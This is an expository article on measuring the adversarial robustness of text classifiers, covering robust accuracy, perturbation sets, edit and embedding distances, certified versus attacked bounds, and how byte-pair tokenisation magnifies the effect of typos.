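# Measuring the Adversarial Robustness of Text Classifiers

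## What a robustness score states

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. Some classifiers filter spam, while others sort news stories by topic or judge whether a review is favourable. Developers usually report a classifier's accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test texts it labels correctly. A robustness score measures how the classifier performs when someone changes a text in a way that should not affect its label, such as adding a typo or substituting a synonym.

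An adversarial example is an altered input of this kind that the classifier gets wrong. The idea is older than today's neural networks. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) traces it to emails that spammers were crafting by 2004 to get past filters. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a classifier correctly labelled the one-line film review "you've seen them a million times" as negative. Changing "seen" to "sern" flipped the label to positive, though a human reader would take this for a typo and still read the review as negative.

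### From a string to a label

The classifier receives the review as a string of characters, which a tokeniser splits into tokens. Tokens are the pieces in the model's vocabulary, and may be words, parts of words or single characters. The classifier in the "sern" example works on characters, so the typo changes exactly one token, but it can change several with other tokenisers.

An embedding layer then replaces each token with a vector, a list of real numbers that the model has learned or taken from elsewhere. Lei and colleagues describe this layer as the transition from discrete input to continuous space. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) starts with vectors of 300 numbers per word. At that size, the film review becomes an array of 2,400 numbers, because it has eight tokens (seven words, counting "'ve" as one, and a full stop).

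The remaining steps depend on the model. The simplest classifier that Jia and colleagues built averages the word vectors and passes the average through a small network. In a transformer encoder, as described in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024), the embedding also depends on a token's position. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position from a weighted mixture of the vectors at all positions, and an output function turns a final vector into a score.

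A classifier with several labels gives each label k a score F_k(x), and its answer is the label with the highest score. If y is the correct label, the margin is the lead of that label over its closest rival:

m(x, y) = F_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of F_k(x)

The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. Suppose a negative review scores 1.9 for negative and 0.6 for positive, a margin of 1.3. If a typo changes the scores to 0.8 and 1.1, the margin falls to −0.3 and the label flips. The arithmetic after the embedding layer is usually continuous, so a slight change in the vectors changes the scores slightly. But a typo is a discrete change, because no letter lies halfway between "e" and "r", and the vectors for the two may be far apart.

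### Robust accuracy

To score robustness one must first say which changes count. The perturbation set B(x) contains all the altered versions of x on which the classifier's answer must stay the same, together with x itself. For n test inputs x_i with correct labels y_i, the robust accuracy of a classifier f is

RA(f, B) = (1/n) × Σ_i 1[ f(x′) = y_i for every x′ in B(x_i) ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. Put in terms of margins, an input counts only if the smallest margin anywhere in its perturbation set is above zero.

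This measure is severe because the classifier must be right on every variant of a text. Huang and colleagues allowed up to three typos in a sentence, each replacing a letter with one fixed neighbour on the keyboard. The film review has 26 letters, so it has 26 variants with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, or 2,951 in all. The classifier gets the variant whose only error is "sern" wrong, so the review adds nothing to its robust accuracy, even if it classifies the other 2,950 correctly.

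A larger perturbation set can lower robust accuracy but never raise it, so a percentage reported without its perturbation set has no definite meaning. A robust accuracy of 60% against three typos may well be a better result than 70% against one.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classifier can be confidently wrong both at an input and all around it, so robust accuracy requires answers to be correct as well as stable. A program that calls every review negative is perfectly stable. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, it has a robust accuracy of 50% against any perturbation set that preserves the labels, so a classifier with a robust accuracy in the forties on that test scores lower than a program that ignores its input.

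### The norm ball

Research on images settled early on a standard choice of B(x), and much of the work on text starts from it. The choice is a norm ball, all points within a fixed distance ε of the input:

B(x) = { x + δ : ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε }

The subscript p says how to measure the size of the change δ. With p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line length, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single coordinate. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, use ε = 8/255 with p = ∞ for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each colour value may then move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. This one line of notation supplies four things:

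- The dimension is fixed. Every CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so an altered image lines up with the original number by number. One inserted word shifts everything after it in a text.
- There is a metric. Any two images have a distance, and it makes sense to call one change twice as large as another.
- Gradients exist. Scores vary smoothly with pixel values, so an attacker can compute which direction lowers the margin fastest and take a small step that way.
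- The radius can be small enough to leave the true label alone. Croce and colleagues rely on thresholds chosen so that the label should stay the same for each ordinary image throughout the ball. In a text, a single "not" can reverse the label.

Image results are comparable across years because everyone uses the same ball. The best CIFAR-10 entry that Croce and colleagues show, from March 2021, scored 66.56%. The most robust model surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) scores 75.28%, and 93.6% on unaltered images. Croce and colleagues call resistance to small changes within the ball necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

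Nearly every point in the same ball around a text's embedding vectors corresponds to no text, because the vocabulary is finite. Boxes are no better suited to text. Huang and colleagues note that a box drawn around all sentences with a few substitutions would also include sentences with every symbol replaced. Text therefore needs its own distances and perturbation sets.

### Why the exact value is rarely available

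The size of a text's perturbation set depends heavily on the text's length, which varies considerably across the three English datasets that recur in this literature. SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), consists of single sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. *Fine-grained Sentiment Classification using BERT* (2019) reports that SST has 11,855 sentences, taken from the website Rotten Tomatoes. IMDB, formally Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, has 25,000 strongly worded film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, which average about 221 words according to *Graph Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2023). AG News consists of the titles and descriptions of news stories, labelled with one of four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology). *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) reports that it has 120,000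 training and 7,600 test items.

For a short sentence, one can test every variant. Huang and colleagues did so on SST, where the largest set for a single sentence held 5,136 variants with up to three synonym swaps and 1,436,026 with up to three typos. On AG News they had to stop at two typos. IMDB reviews have too many variants for this method. Jia and colleagues let every word vary at once, each within a short list of similar words, and found that the median review has 10^31 variants. A machine that classified a billion variants per second would need about 3 × 10^14 years to finish one such review.

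Better search methods do not remove the difficulty in general. Lei and colleagues proved that finding the best attack on a text classifier with a limited number of replacements is NP-hard, even for some classifiers with a simple convex form. No known algorithm for this problem keeps its running time from growing extremely fast in the worst cases. For ordinary feedforward networks, Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that a complete check over a region of inputs is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues also built *Reluplex* (2017), an exact verifier that they demonstrated on networks for the prototype aircraft system ACAS Xu.

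Sälzer and colleagues asked a related question about transformer encoders: whether any input produces a given output. For an idealised class of encoders with no limit on input length, the question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer it in every case. With a length limit it becomes decidable, but it is NP-complete or harder, depending on how the limit is written. The undecidability matters less here because a list of typos is finite, so a computer could check all of it given enough time. These are also worst-case results, and some cases are much easier. For a linear classifier on a norm ball, a simple formula gives the exact answer.

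### Two bounds and the space between them

Since the exact value is out of reach, researchers close in on it from both sides. An attack is a search through B(x) for a variant that the classifier gets wrong. If it finds one, the input is certainly not robust. If it finds none, the classifier may be robust there or the search may have been poor. A certificate is a proof that no such variant exists (some methods prove this only up to a small, stated probability of error). If the proof fails, the classifier may still be robust, because, as Jia and colleagues explain, practical proofs cover a larger range of outcomes than the real variants can produce. Hence

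certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

provided that all three refer to the same test inputs and the same perturbation set. An attack that strays outside B(x) yields no upper bound on anything.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 880 of 1,000 unaltered test reviews. An attack makes it mislabel 230 of those, leaving 650, so accuracy under attack is 65%. A certification method proves 400 of the 650 safe, so certified accuracy is 40%. Robust accuracy lies somewhere between 40% and 65%, because the remaining 250 reviews are undecided. A better attack might break all of them, or a better proof might show that they are all safe. There is no particular reason to use the midpoint, 52.5%, as an estimate. The range is not a confidence interval, since testing more reviews would reduce the sampling error in each bound but would not bring the bounds together. The bounds also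 cannot be used to rank this classifier against another whose bounds are 50% and 60%.

Some papers instead report the attack success rate, here 230 out of 880, or 26%. *RobustBlack* (2024) prefers it because robust accuracy also depends on the classifier's accuracy before the attack. The success rate still depends on the strength of the attack, so a low rate can come from a robust classifier or a weak search.

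Huang and colleagues' results show how much this matters in practice, because they could compute all the figures. They trained small character-level classifiers on SST in four ways and allowed up to three typos. They attacked the classifiers with HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose substitutions.

| Training method | Unaltered text | Under attack | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
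| Random typos added | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| Against HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| For provable bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The third classifier scores highest of the four under attack, but it actually fails on about two thirds of the sentences it appears to withstand, and the fourth is far more robust. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the third classifier because it was trained against the same attack used to test it, though many evaluations share that flaw. The score under attack is an upper bound, and it is not always as far above the exact score. With the much smaller sets of synonym swaps, the same kind of training scored 76.8% under attack and 74.6% exactly. Readers could not distinguish these two cases without the last column.

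Lower bounds can mislead in the opposite direction. Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of their leaderboard because these lower bounds are often far below a model's actual robustness, particularly if the model was not trained for certification.

### Worst case and chance

All of these quantities concern the worst member of the perturbation set. A different and gentler question is how the classifier does on a typical member. If Q(x) is a random process that alters x, by striking wrong keys at some natural rate for instance, the average-case score is

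(1/n) × Σ_i Pr[ f(x′) = y_i ], with x′ drawn from Q(x_i)

Croce and colleagues score blurred and other corrupted images by accuracy averaged over the types and severities of corruption. Average accuracy and robust accuracy can differ greatly. If the lone "sern" were the only one of the 2,951 variants to fool the classifier, a variant drawn at random would get the right label 99.97% of the time, but the review would still count as a failure in robust accuracy. Brau and colleagues observe that adversarial changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large.

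The worst case matters when a spammer can keep trying until a message gets through. A shop that sorts badly typed customer reviews probably has more use for the average. Success on one measure does not carry over to the other. In the experiment on SST, adding random typos to the training data raised exact robust accuracy only from 10.3% to 13.7%.

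## Distances and perturbation sets for text

Robust accuracy and both of its bounds depend on the perturbation set B(x), so an evaluator has to decide which altered texts belong in it. The evaluator can choose a distance and include every text within some radius r of the original, or list the permitted changes. Ideally, the distance is a metric, meaning that it is never negative, equals zero only for identical texts, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality (a route through a third text is never shorter than the direct one).

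### Counting edits

Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. "The movie was good" and "the film was good" differ in one word, so their Hamming distance over words is 1. It is a metric among texts of the same length, but it has no value for two texts of different lengths. The number of texts at distance exactly k from a text of n words is

C(n, k) × (V − 1)^k

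where V is the size of the vocabulary and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n positions. Take a ten-word review and a vocabulary of 30,000 words. One substitution gives 10 × 29,999 = 299,990 texts, and exactly two give 45 × 29,999², or about 4 × 10^10. If all ten words may change, there are 30,000^10 texts, about 6 × 10^44, and nearly all of them are gibberish.

Levenshtein distance also allows insertions and deletions. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, define it by working through two sequences a and b from the front. Write a′ and b′ for the sequences without their first symbols. If the first symbols match, lev(a, b) = lev(a′, b′). If they differ,

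lev(a, b) = 1 + min{ lev(a′, b), lev(a, b′), lev(a′, b′) }

and once one sequence runs out, the cost is the number of symbols left in the other. The symbols may be words or characters, and the choice matters: changing "good" to "bad" costs one word but three characters. As Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey, Levenshtein distance satisfies all the conditions for a metric.

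The word-level Levenshtein ball of radius 1 around the same ten-word review contains the original, 299,990 substitutions, 329,990 insertions and at most 10 deletions, for a total of up to 629,991 texts. Character-level balls are much smaller because the alphabet is small. "The movie was good" has 18 characters, including spaces, and only 981 strings lie within one edit of it, counting the original, if the alphabet is 26 letters and a space.

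Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *AdaptDel* that the distance is not symmetric if an evaluator allows deletions without insertions, or the reverse. With deletions only, "the movie was not good" can become "the movie was good" in one step, but the reverse change is impossible.

### Listing synonyms

A synonym set S(w) lists the replacements allowed for the word w. The perturbation set then contains every text that keeps each word or swaps it for a listed one, which makes

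(1 + |S(w_1)|) × (1 + |S(w_2)|) × … × (1 + |S(w_n)|)

texts in all. With four synonyms per word, a ten-word review has 5^10 = 9,765,625 variants, counting the original. A cap of three swaps cuts this to 8,441. The number of words never changes. The lists alone do not define a distance, and counting swaps need not produce a metric either, since a list can run one way: "fine" may appear under "good" when "good" does not appear under "fine".

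Synonym sets are appealing partly for computational reasons. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that if the synonym lists are short, a box around the embeddings does not contain every sentence of the same length.

This synonym set has about 30 times as many members as the Hamming ball of radius 1, but neither contains the other, so a classifier could do better on either one. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues compare certificates for different kinds of edit by the base-10 logarithm of the number of texts covered. On that scale, the Hamming ball scores 5.5, the word-level Levenshtein ball 5.8 and the synonym set 7.0. This measure allows different kinds of sets to be compared by size, but it gives a gibberish variant the same weight as a plausible one.

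### Measuring in vectors

An evaluator can also compare texts after the embedding layer, by taking the norm ‖x − x′‖_p of the difference between their vectors. For texts of equal length, this is a metric as long as no two words share a vector. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, distinguish continuous robustness, which requires the same answer at every point of a norm ball, from discrete robustness, which requires it only at the points of the ball that correspond to actual sequences of words. Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness, but not the reverse. A small region of wrong answers can sharply reduce the radius a verifier reports, even if no text maps to any point in that region.

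To compare vector sequences of different lengths, Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the ERP distance of Chen and Ng. It follows the Levenshtein recursion, but a substitution adds the norm of the difference between the two vectors, and an insertion or deletion adds the norm of the inserted or deleted vector. If the symbols are one-hot vectors and the norm is the p-norm with p = ∞, every edit adds 1, so ERP equals the Levenshtein distance.

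Sentence embeddings avoid the problem of length by reducing the whole text to one vector. Different texts can share a vector, so the distance is not strictly a metric on texts. If the embedding is the average of the word vectors, for example, the distance between "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" is zero.

Semantic-similarity models score how close two texts are in meaning, and the perturbation set contains every text whose similarity to the original is above a threshold. Two common choices are the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which compares sentence vectors, and BERTScore, which matches token vectors from BERT, a pre-trained transformer encoder. These models can compare texts of different lengths, but their scores are not guaranteed to behave like a metric.

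### Three meanings of "unbounded"

People sometimes call the changes an attacker can make to a text unbounded, and they may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the set is too large to enumerate, like the 6 × 10^44 ten-word texts or the 10^31 variants that Jia and colleagues counted for the median film review. Such a set is still finite, and a proof can sometimes cover it without checking each member.

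They may mean that the set is infinite because the text can grow without limit. For example, there are infinitely many texts that begin with a given review and continue with any amount of irrelevant material. A Levenshtein ball of radius r is finite if the vocabulary is finite, because r edits add at most r symbols to a text. A similarity threshold alone does not limit the length of the text, but a classifier's maximum input length does.

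Or they may mean that a small edit has no small bound on its effect. The relevant quantity is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for which

|m(x, y) − m(x′, y)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

for all pairs of texts, where m is the margin. If a one-letter typo takes the margin from 1.3 to −0.3, L is at least 1.6 for character-level Levenshtein distance. Abad Rocamora and colleagues derived an upper bound on L for convolutional classifiers by multiplying together a bound for each layer. Transformers are harder. Luo and colleagues cite a proof by Kim and colleagues that standard dot-product self-attention, the mechanism by which each position draws on the others, has no global Lipschitz constant. That result concerns arbitrary real vectors. Over a finite set of texts the largest change in a classifier's score is always finite, but it may be far too large to be of any use.

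### Five hard cases

Suppose the original review is "the movie was good". Two of the following changes reverse its label and three should not.

| Altered text | Same label? | Hamming, words | Levenshtein, words | Levenshtein, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the movie was bad | No | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| the movie was not good | No | No value | 1 | 4 |
| the movue was good | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| an enjoyable thriller | Yes | No value | 4 | 17 |
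| the original plus 36 words about parking | Yes | No value | 36 | about 200 |

At radius 1, word-level Levenshtein distance includes the misspelling and both edits that change the label, but excludes the paraphrase and the addition. Character-level distance does better on these examples, since radius 1 includes only the misspelling. But changing one letter can still reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "the restored version is now worth seeing" becomes "the restored version is not worth seeing".

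A perturbation set built from a carefully made synonym list excludes both edits that change the label, because the list does not pair "good" with "bad" and swapping words cannot insert "not". The classifier is therefore never required to keep a label that has become wrong in these examples. The set also excludes the three harmless changes (the misspelling, the paraphrase and the parking notes), so it does not test whether the classifier is robust to them.

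The embedding distance between "good" and "bad" is often small despite their opposite meanings, as La Malfa and Kwiatkowska observe, because many embeddings give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. A misspelling can be much further from the original word if the vocabulary lacks it, although a tokeniser that splits words into pieces complicates this. If the sentence vector is an average of word vectors, the 36 added words make up 90% of it, so the verdict that decides the label contributes very little.

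Similarity models should in principle do best on the paraphrase, but they have trouble elsewhere. *PerturbScore* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AG News item of about 30 words on Apple's recall of laptop batteries. TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with supposed near-synonyms, changed five of them, turning "Apple" into "Mitt" and "recall" into "reminds". The result scored 0.889 on USE and 0.951 on BERTScore. A second version, with five words replaced at random, had "Overcast" for "Apple" and "trenton" for "voluntarily", and scored 0.880 and 0.947. Both versions would pass any USE threshold below 0.88. A BERT classifier changed its label from science and technology to business on the TextFooler version, with 81% confidence, but kept the correct label on the random version, with 90% confidence. One news item proves little about similarity models in general, but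 it shows that they can give fairly obvious nonsense a high score.

### Why a single radius fails

The hard cases supply the premises of an argument that no edit radius can be right:

1. A ball of radius r contains every text within distance r of the original.
2. Robust accuracy requires one answer throughout the ball, so every text in it should deserve the original label.
3. "The movie was bad" is one word away from "the movie was good" and deserves a different label, so r must be less than 1.
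4. "An enjoyable thriller" is four words away and deserves the same label, so a ball that covers paraphrases needs an r of at least 4.
5. No number is both less than 1 and at least 4.

Counting characters does not help, because r would have to be less than 3 to exclude the change of label and at least 17 to include the paraphrase. Setting a separate radius for each text does not help either, because both requirements come from the same review. The same problem arises with any distance that places some paraphrase of a text at least as far from it as some edit that changes its label.

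Step 3 is weaker for long texts. Replacing one "good" with "bad" will rarely reverse the verdict of a 221-word review, so a radius of 1 causes few problems. But a full paraphrase of that review might take 200 edits, and a radius of 200 would also include hostile versions of it.

One could try to define a better distance, under which texts with the same label are always nearer than texts with different labels. A simple example is a distance of 0 between texts whose labels agree and 1 between texts whose labels differ. Computing this distance requires the correct label of every text, which is what the classifier is supposed to predict. The ball around one favourable review would also contain all other favourable reviews, so a mistake on any of them would count as a failure on every one.

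Norm balls can also contain inputs with different correct labels. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that when a norm matches human perception poorly, robustness to large changes under that norm forces a classifier to ignore differences that matter. Its attacks changed the correct label without changing the classifier's prediction, even inside balls where the classifier was provably robust. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends choosing radii carefully and asking people at what point the true label becomes ambiguous.

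### Semantic robustness

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska conclude that the unit of change should be a linguistic rule. Their definition starts from an idealised oracle, which labels every film review correctly and rejects any text that is not one, such as a recipe for risotto. A rule R takes a review s and produces a set of altered reviews, none of which the oracle rejects. Let p be the classifier's performance on the ordinary task and p′ its performance on the altered reviews. The classifier is semantically robust for R and s if

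E[p′] ≥ p − τ

where E is the average over the altered reviews and τ is a small tolerance.

This definition differs from robust accuracy in two ways. First, the correct label may change. For example, a negation rule turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", and the classifier must then predict negative. Second, the condition applies to an average, so a classifier can satisfy it and still fail on some reviews. The definition also covers synonym swaps, because a rule can be a list of replacements.

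One test of this idea used templates filled with interchangeable words, covering negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm. For each of four network types, 20 small networks trained on SST-2 averaged about 90% on the ordinary test set but only 40% to 48% on negation, where guessing would give about 50%. A fine-tuned BERT also scored 90% on SST-2 but reached 79% on negation and 70% on mixed sentiment, so the templates showed differences between models that ordinary accuracy did not.

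Training for continuous robustness did not reliably help. Accuracy on mixed-sentiment templates dropped from 47% to below 30% for fully connected networks, but accuracy on negation templates rose from 38% to as much as 50% for convolutional networks. These results are weak evidence about larger balls, because the radii were 0.001 and 0.01 in an embedding space about 3.17 across. Adding examples of negation to the training data worked somewhat better. In one comparison, it raised accuracy on unseen negated sentences from 49% to 55%, while accuracy on SST-2 fell from 90.4% to 88.4%.

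The main weakness is the need for an oracle, which nobody has. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska fix the label of each template in advance, and some of those labels are debatable. For example, one template can produce "This horror movie is not extremely boring", which counts as a positive review, though many readers would call it faint praise at best. Checking such labels requires human judges.

Narrow perturbation sets are defensible even if the whole case against a single radius is right, because B(x) need not contain every harmless variant of a text. If an evaluator lists particular keyboard typos or synonyms, readers can inspect the list, remove the members that change the label, and repeat the test on another classifier. Any failure on the remaining members is a real failure. For small sets, the evaluator can also compute exact robust accuracy, as Huang, Stanforth and colleagues did with typos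 on SST. The templates for negation are also explicit lists. A perfect score on typos leaves paraphrases untested, but it is misleading only if someone reports it as robustness in general. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues are suitably modest about their choice of edit distance, which they call a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

### PerturbScore: sizing an edit by its effect

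Li and colleagues took a different approach to the size of an edit. They asked how large a continuous change to the embeddings would disturb the model equally. For an original text S and an edited text S′ they measured the disturbance as

‖f(S′) − f(S)‖₂ / ( ‖f(S′)‖₂ × ‖f(S)‖₂ )

where f is the classifier's output. They then searched norm balls around the original embeddings, starting at radius zero and widening by 0.01 at a time. In each ball they ran projected gradient descent for up to 15 steps. This method moves the embeddings in the direction that most increases the classifier's error and pulls them back whenever they leave the ball. The first radius ε at which the disturbance matched that of the edit, to within 0.005, became the size of the edit. If the disturbance overshot, they discarded the example.

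The search is slow, so a second network, PerturbScorer, was trained to predict ε directly. Its input is the original text with each replacement in brackets after the word it replaces. The data came from IMDB, with up to 30 words replaced, and AG News, with up to 15. Some of these words were chosen by TextFooler and others at random. The target models were a fine-tuned BERT and one trained with FreeLB, which adds adversarial changes to the embeddings during training.

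The matching usually worked, but the search discarded 8% to 25% of the examples, depending on the setting. Li and colleagues then used Kendall's correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) to check how well various measures ranked edits by ε.

| Measure of the edit | Kendall correlation with ε |
|---|---|
| Number of words replaced | 0.44 to 0.52 |
| USE | 0.44 to 0.58 |
| BERTScore | 0.47 to 0.60 |
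| PerturbScorer | 0.70 to 0.83 |

PerturbScorer had an advantage because it was the only measure trained on values of ε. Its lead shrank when it was trained on a different kind of edit or a different dataset. On random edits to IMDB reviews, it scored 0.71 after training on similar edits, 0.58 after training on TextFooler's edits, and 0.48 after training on AG News. Edit distance, which counts replaced words, scored 0.49 on the same test. Li and colleagues describe the correlation across datasets as weaker but still better than edit distance. On this test, that is true only of a second correlation they report, Spearman's, and only by a small margin (0.644 against 0.635).

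PerturbScore is useful for predicting how strongly a given model will react to an edit, but it cannot supply the missing distance for B(x) because ε depends on the model. For TextFooler's edits to AG News, 52% of the matched examples had an ε of 0.2 or less on the ordinary BERT, against 20% on the FreeLB version, so the perturbation set would differ between classifiers. ε can also be close to zero for an edit that reverses the correct label, as when "not" is inserted and the classifier is insensitive to that word. Li and colleagues caution that similar effects do not make the two kinds of change equal in nature. Their search does not require the ball of radius ε to contain the edited text, so a proof of robustness throughout that ball might not cover the edit that determined its size.

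## How tokenisation changes the size of an edit

Counts of edited characters or words measure how much a person changed a text. Most current classifiers receive text as tokens, so the size of the change in their input also depends on the tokeniser. The token-edit distance between two strings is the Levenshtein distance between their token sequences. For example, "the movie was good" and "the movue was good" are one character apart, but they may be one, three or four tokens apart under different tokenisers. Comparing a robustness score for typos with one for token edits therefore requires knowing how character distance relates to token distance.

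### Byte-pair encoding on a word and its misspelling

The GPT-2, Llama and Qwen families of language models use tokenisers based on byte-pair encoding (BPE). *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how BPE builds a vocabulary. It starts with all the single characters, then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in the training text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The result is a merge table, a list of rules in order of priority. To tokenise a new string, the program splits it into characters, then repeatedly applies the highest-priority rule that fits, at the leftmost place it fits, until no rule fits.

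GPT-2's table has 50,000 rules. An invented table with four is enough to show the effect of a typo:

1. i + e → ie
2. m + o → mo
3. v + ie → vie
4. mo + vie → movie

| Step | "movie" | "movue" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | m, o, v, i, e | m, o, v, u, e |
| Rule 1 | m, o, v, ie | no change |
| Rule 2 | mo, v, ie | mo, v, u, e |
| Rule 3 | mo, vie | no change |
| Rule 4 | movie | no change |

The tokeniser encodes the correct spelling as one token and the misspelling as four. Changing the first sequence into the second takes one substitution and three insertions, so one character edit causes four token edits. The typo blocks the first merge, which also prevents the third and fourth merges because they depend on the first.

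The number of token edits depends on where the typo falls. "Moxie" becomes mo, x, ie, which is three edits from the single token "movie". Inserting an x between the last two letters gives "movixe", which becomes mo, v, i, x, e and is five edits away. The number also depends on the vocabulary. If the table had a fifth rule joining u and e, "movue" would be three edits away instead of four. With a character-level tokeniser, each of these typos is one edit.

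Deleting the word "movie" is one token edit under the four-rule table. Replacing "good" with "bad" also counts as one if both are single tokens. In that case, a token-edit ball of radius 1 around "the movie was good" would contain "the movie was bad", whose correct label is different, but exclude the harmless typo "the movue was good". Under character-level distance, the typo is closer to the original than "the movie was bad" is.

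### The average cost of random noise

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how many tokens an edit changes in five real tokenisers: the BPE tokenisers from GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama, a WordPiece tokeniser and a SentencePiece tokeniser. They either replaced each character with a random one with a fixed probability, or deleted each word with the same probability. At a probability of 10%, one character edit changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, and one word deletion changed 1.0 to 1.7.

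They also give a larger ratio, between four and ten, for whole texts compared at equal noise rates. A text has several times as many characters as words, so corrupting 10% of the characters takes many more edits than dropping 10% of the words. Per edit, the ratio is between 1.6 and 3.7, depending on which ends of the two ranges correspond. All the distances they tabulate are per token of the clean text, so readers cannot recompute the per-edit averages from them.

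Tao and colleagues tested nine sentence-embedding models. The main task was STS-B, a benchmark that compares a model's similarity scores for pairs of sentences with human ratings. The models kept 87% to 89% of their clean performance when 10% of words were dropped, but 51% to 63% when 10% of characters were replaced.

The main evidence that tokenisers matter is that models differ more under character noise than under word dropout. Across the nine models, the performance curves varied by 2.2% of their mean under word dropout and by 14.2% under character noise. Among models that shared a tokeniser, the variation under character noise fell to 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another. A further test kept the share of corrupted characters fixed but grouped them into blocks of 1 to 12 neighbouring characters, so that longer blocks hit fewer words. As the blocks grew, the token-edit distance per token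 fell from 0.73 to 0.36, and the variation between models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. This test is better evidence than the comparison of word dropout with character noise, because the kind of noise and its rate hardly change.

In another experiment, Tao and colleagues gave the same further training to three encoders that take subwords as input (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT) and one that takes characters (CANINE). With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its clean performance, while the others kept 49% to 55%. Under word dropout, all four kept 85% to 90%. These results fit the explanation that character edits do more damage when they fragment words into different subwords, but they rest on one character-level model, and CANINE differs from BERT in architecture as well as input. Fragmentation also cannot be the only cause of the damage, because CANINE lost 30% of its performance even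 though each replaced character changed exactly one of its input symbols.

Token-edit distance is a poor guide to how much an edit disturbs a model. At equal token-edit distance, a word edit moved the sentence's vector about three times as far as a character edit did. Tao and colleagues therefore call token count "a strong mediator, not a sufficient statistic". A misspelt word keeps some fragments of the original, and the rest of the sentence helps to identify it, whereas deleting a word removes its content.

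A typo changes two or three times as many tokens as a deleted word, but each token edit does about a third as much damage, so the two differences may roughly cancel. The rates of decline are consistent with this. Performance fell approximately as e^(−kε), where ε is the noise rate, with k between 1.41 and 1.57 for words and between 5.68 and 8.70 for characters. Character noise was about four to six times as harmful at equal rates, and English has five or six characters per word, counting the space. By this rough estimate, an average typo harms these models about as much as an average lost word, and character noise looks so much worse mainly because the same noise rate produces more edits.

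GPT-2 shows a similar pattern in the text it generates. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 300 passages and measured how much the output changed on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing 5% of characters changed it by 0.54 and replacing 5% of tokens by 0.18, though again replacing characters involves more edits. The order depends on the measure. At a rate of 50%, the negative log-likelihood, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability, was higher for token noise (10.2) than for character noise (6.7).

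Chan and colleagues also point out that typos make it hard to compare a model's internal states before and after the edit. If one token becomes four, every later token moves three places, and a position-by-position comparison pairs unrelated words. Their similarity scores for typos combine this misalignment with real changes in those states, so they restricted part of their analysis to edits that preserve the number of tokens. Hamming distance over tokens also fails because of this misalignment.

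Training on noisy text changes how a classifier reacts to the extra token edits, but not how many there are. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without random character noise. On SST-2, training on noise raised accuracy from 55% to 74% when 30% of characters were replaced, and left clean accuracy at 91%. On AG News, it raised accuracy from 61% to 66% at that rate but lowered clean accuracy from 76% to 72%. The noise-trained model was also less accurate on AG News at every rate up to 20%, so on that task noise training would hurt a service that sees only occasional typos.

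All of this noise is random. An attacker can search for the typo that disrupts the most tokens, so a guarantee needs the maximum.

### The worst case for a merge table

*The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding* (Nidhögg, 2026), an unrefereed preprint by an independent researcher, studies that maximum. It builds on Berglund and van der Merwe, who formalised BPE as an ordered list of merge rules. They proved that text added at the end of a string can change at most as many of the tokens before it as there are rules. For text added at the front, they found a list of rules for which the changes can spread without limit, and asked which lists allow this.

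The disturbance an edit causes can mean either the number of token boundaries that shift or the token-edit distance, and the two can differ greatly. Consider a merge table with the single rule a + a → aa. The string "aaaaaa" becomes aa, aa, aa. Adding one more a at the front gives aa, aa, aa, a. The first original letter now pairs with the new one, the second with the third, and the fourth with the fifth, while the sixth stands alone. Every token boundary before the end has shifted relative to the original letters, and the same would happen in a string of a million letters. The token-edit distance is still 1, because the sequence has only gained a token at the end.

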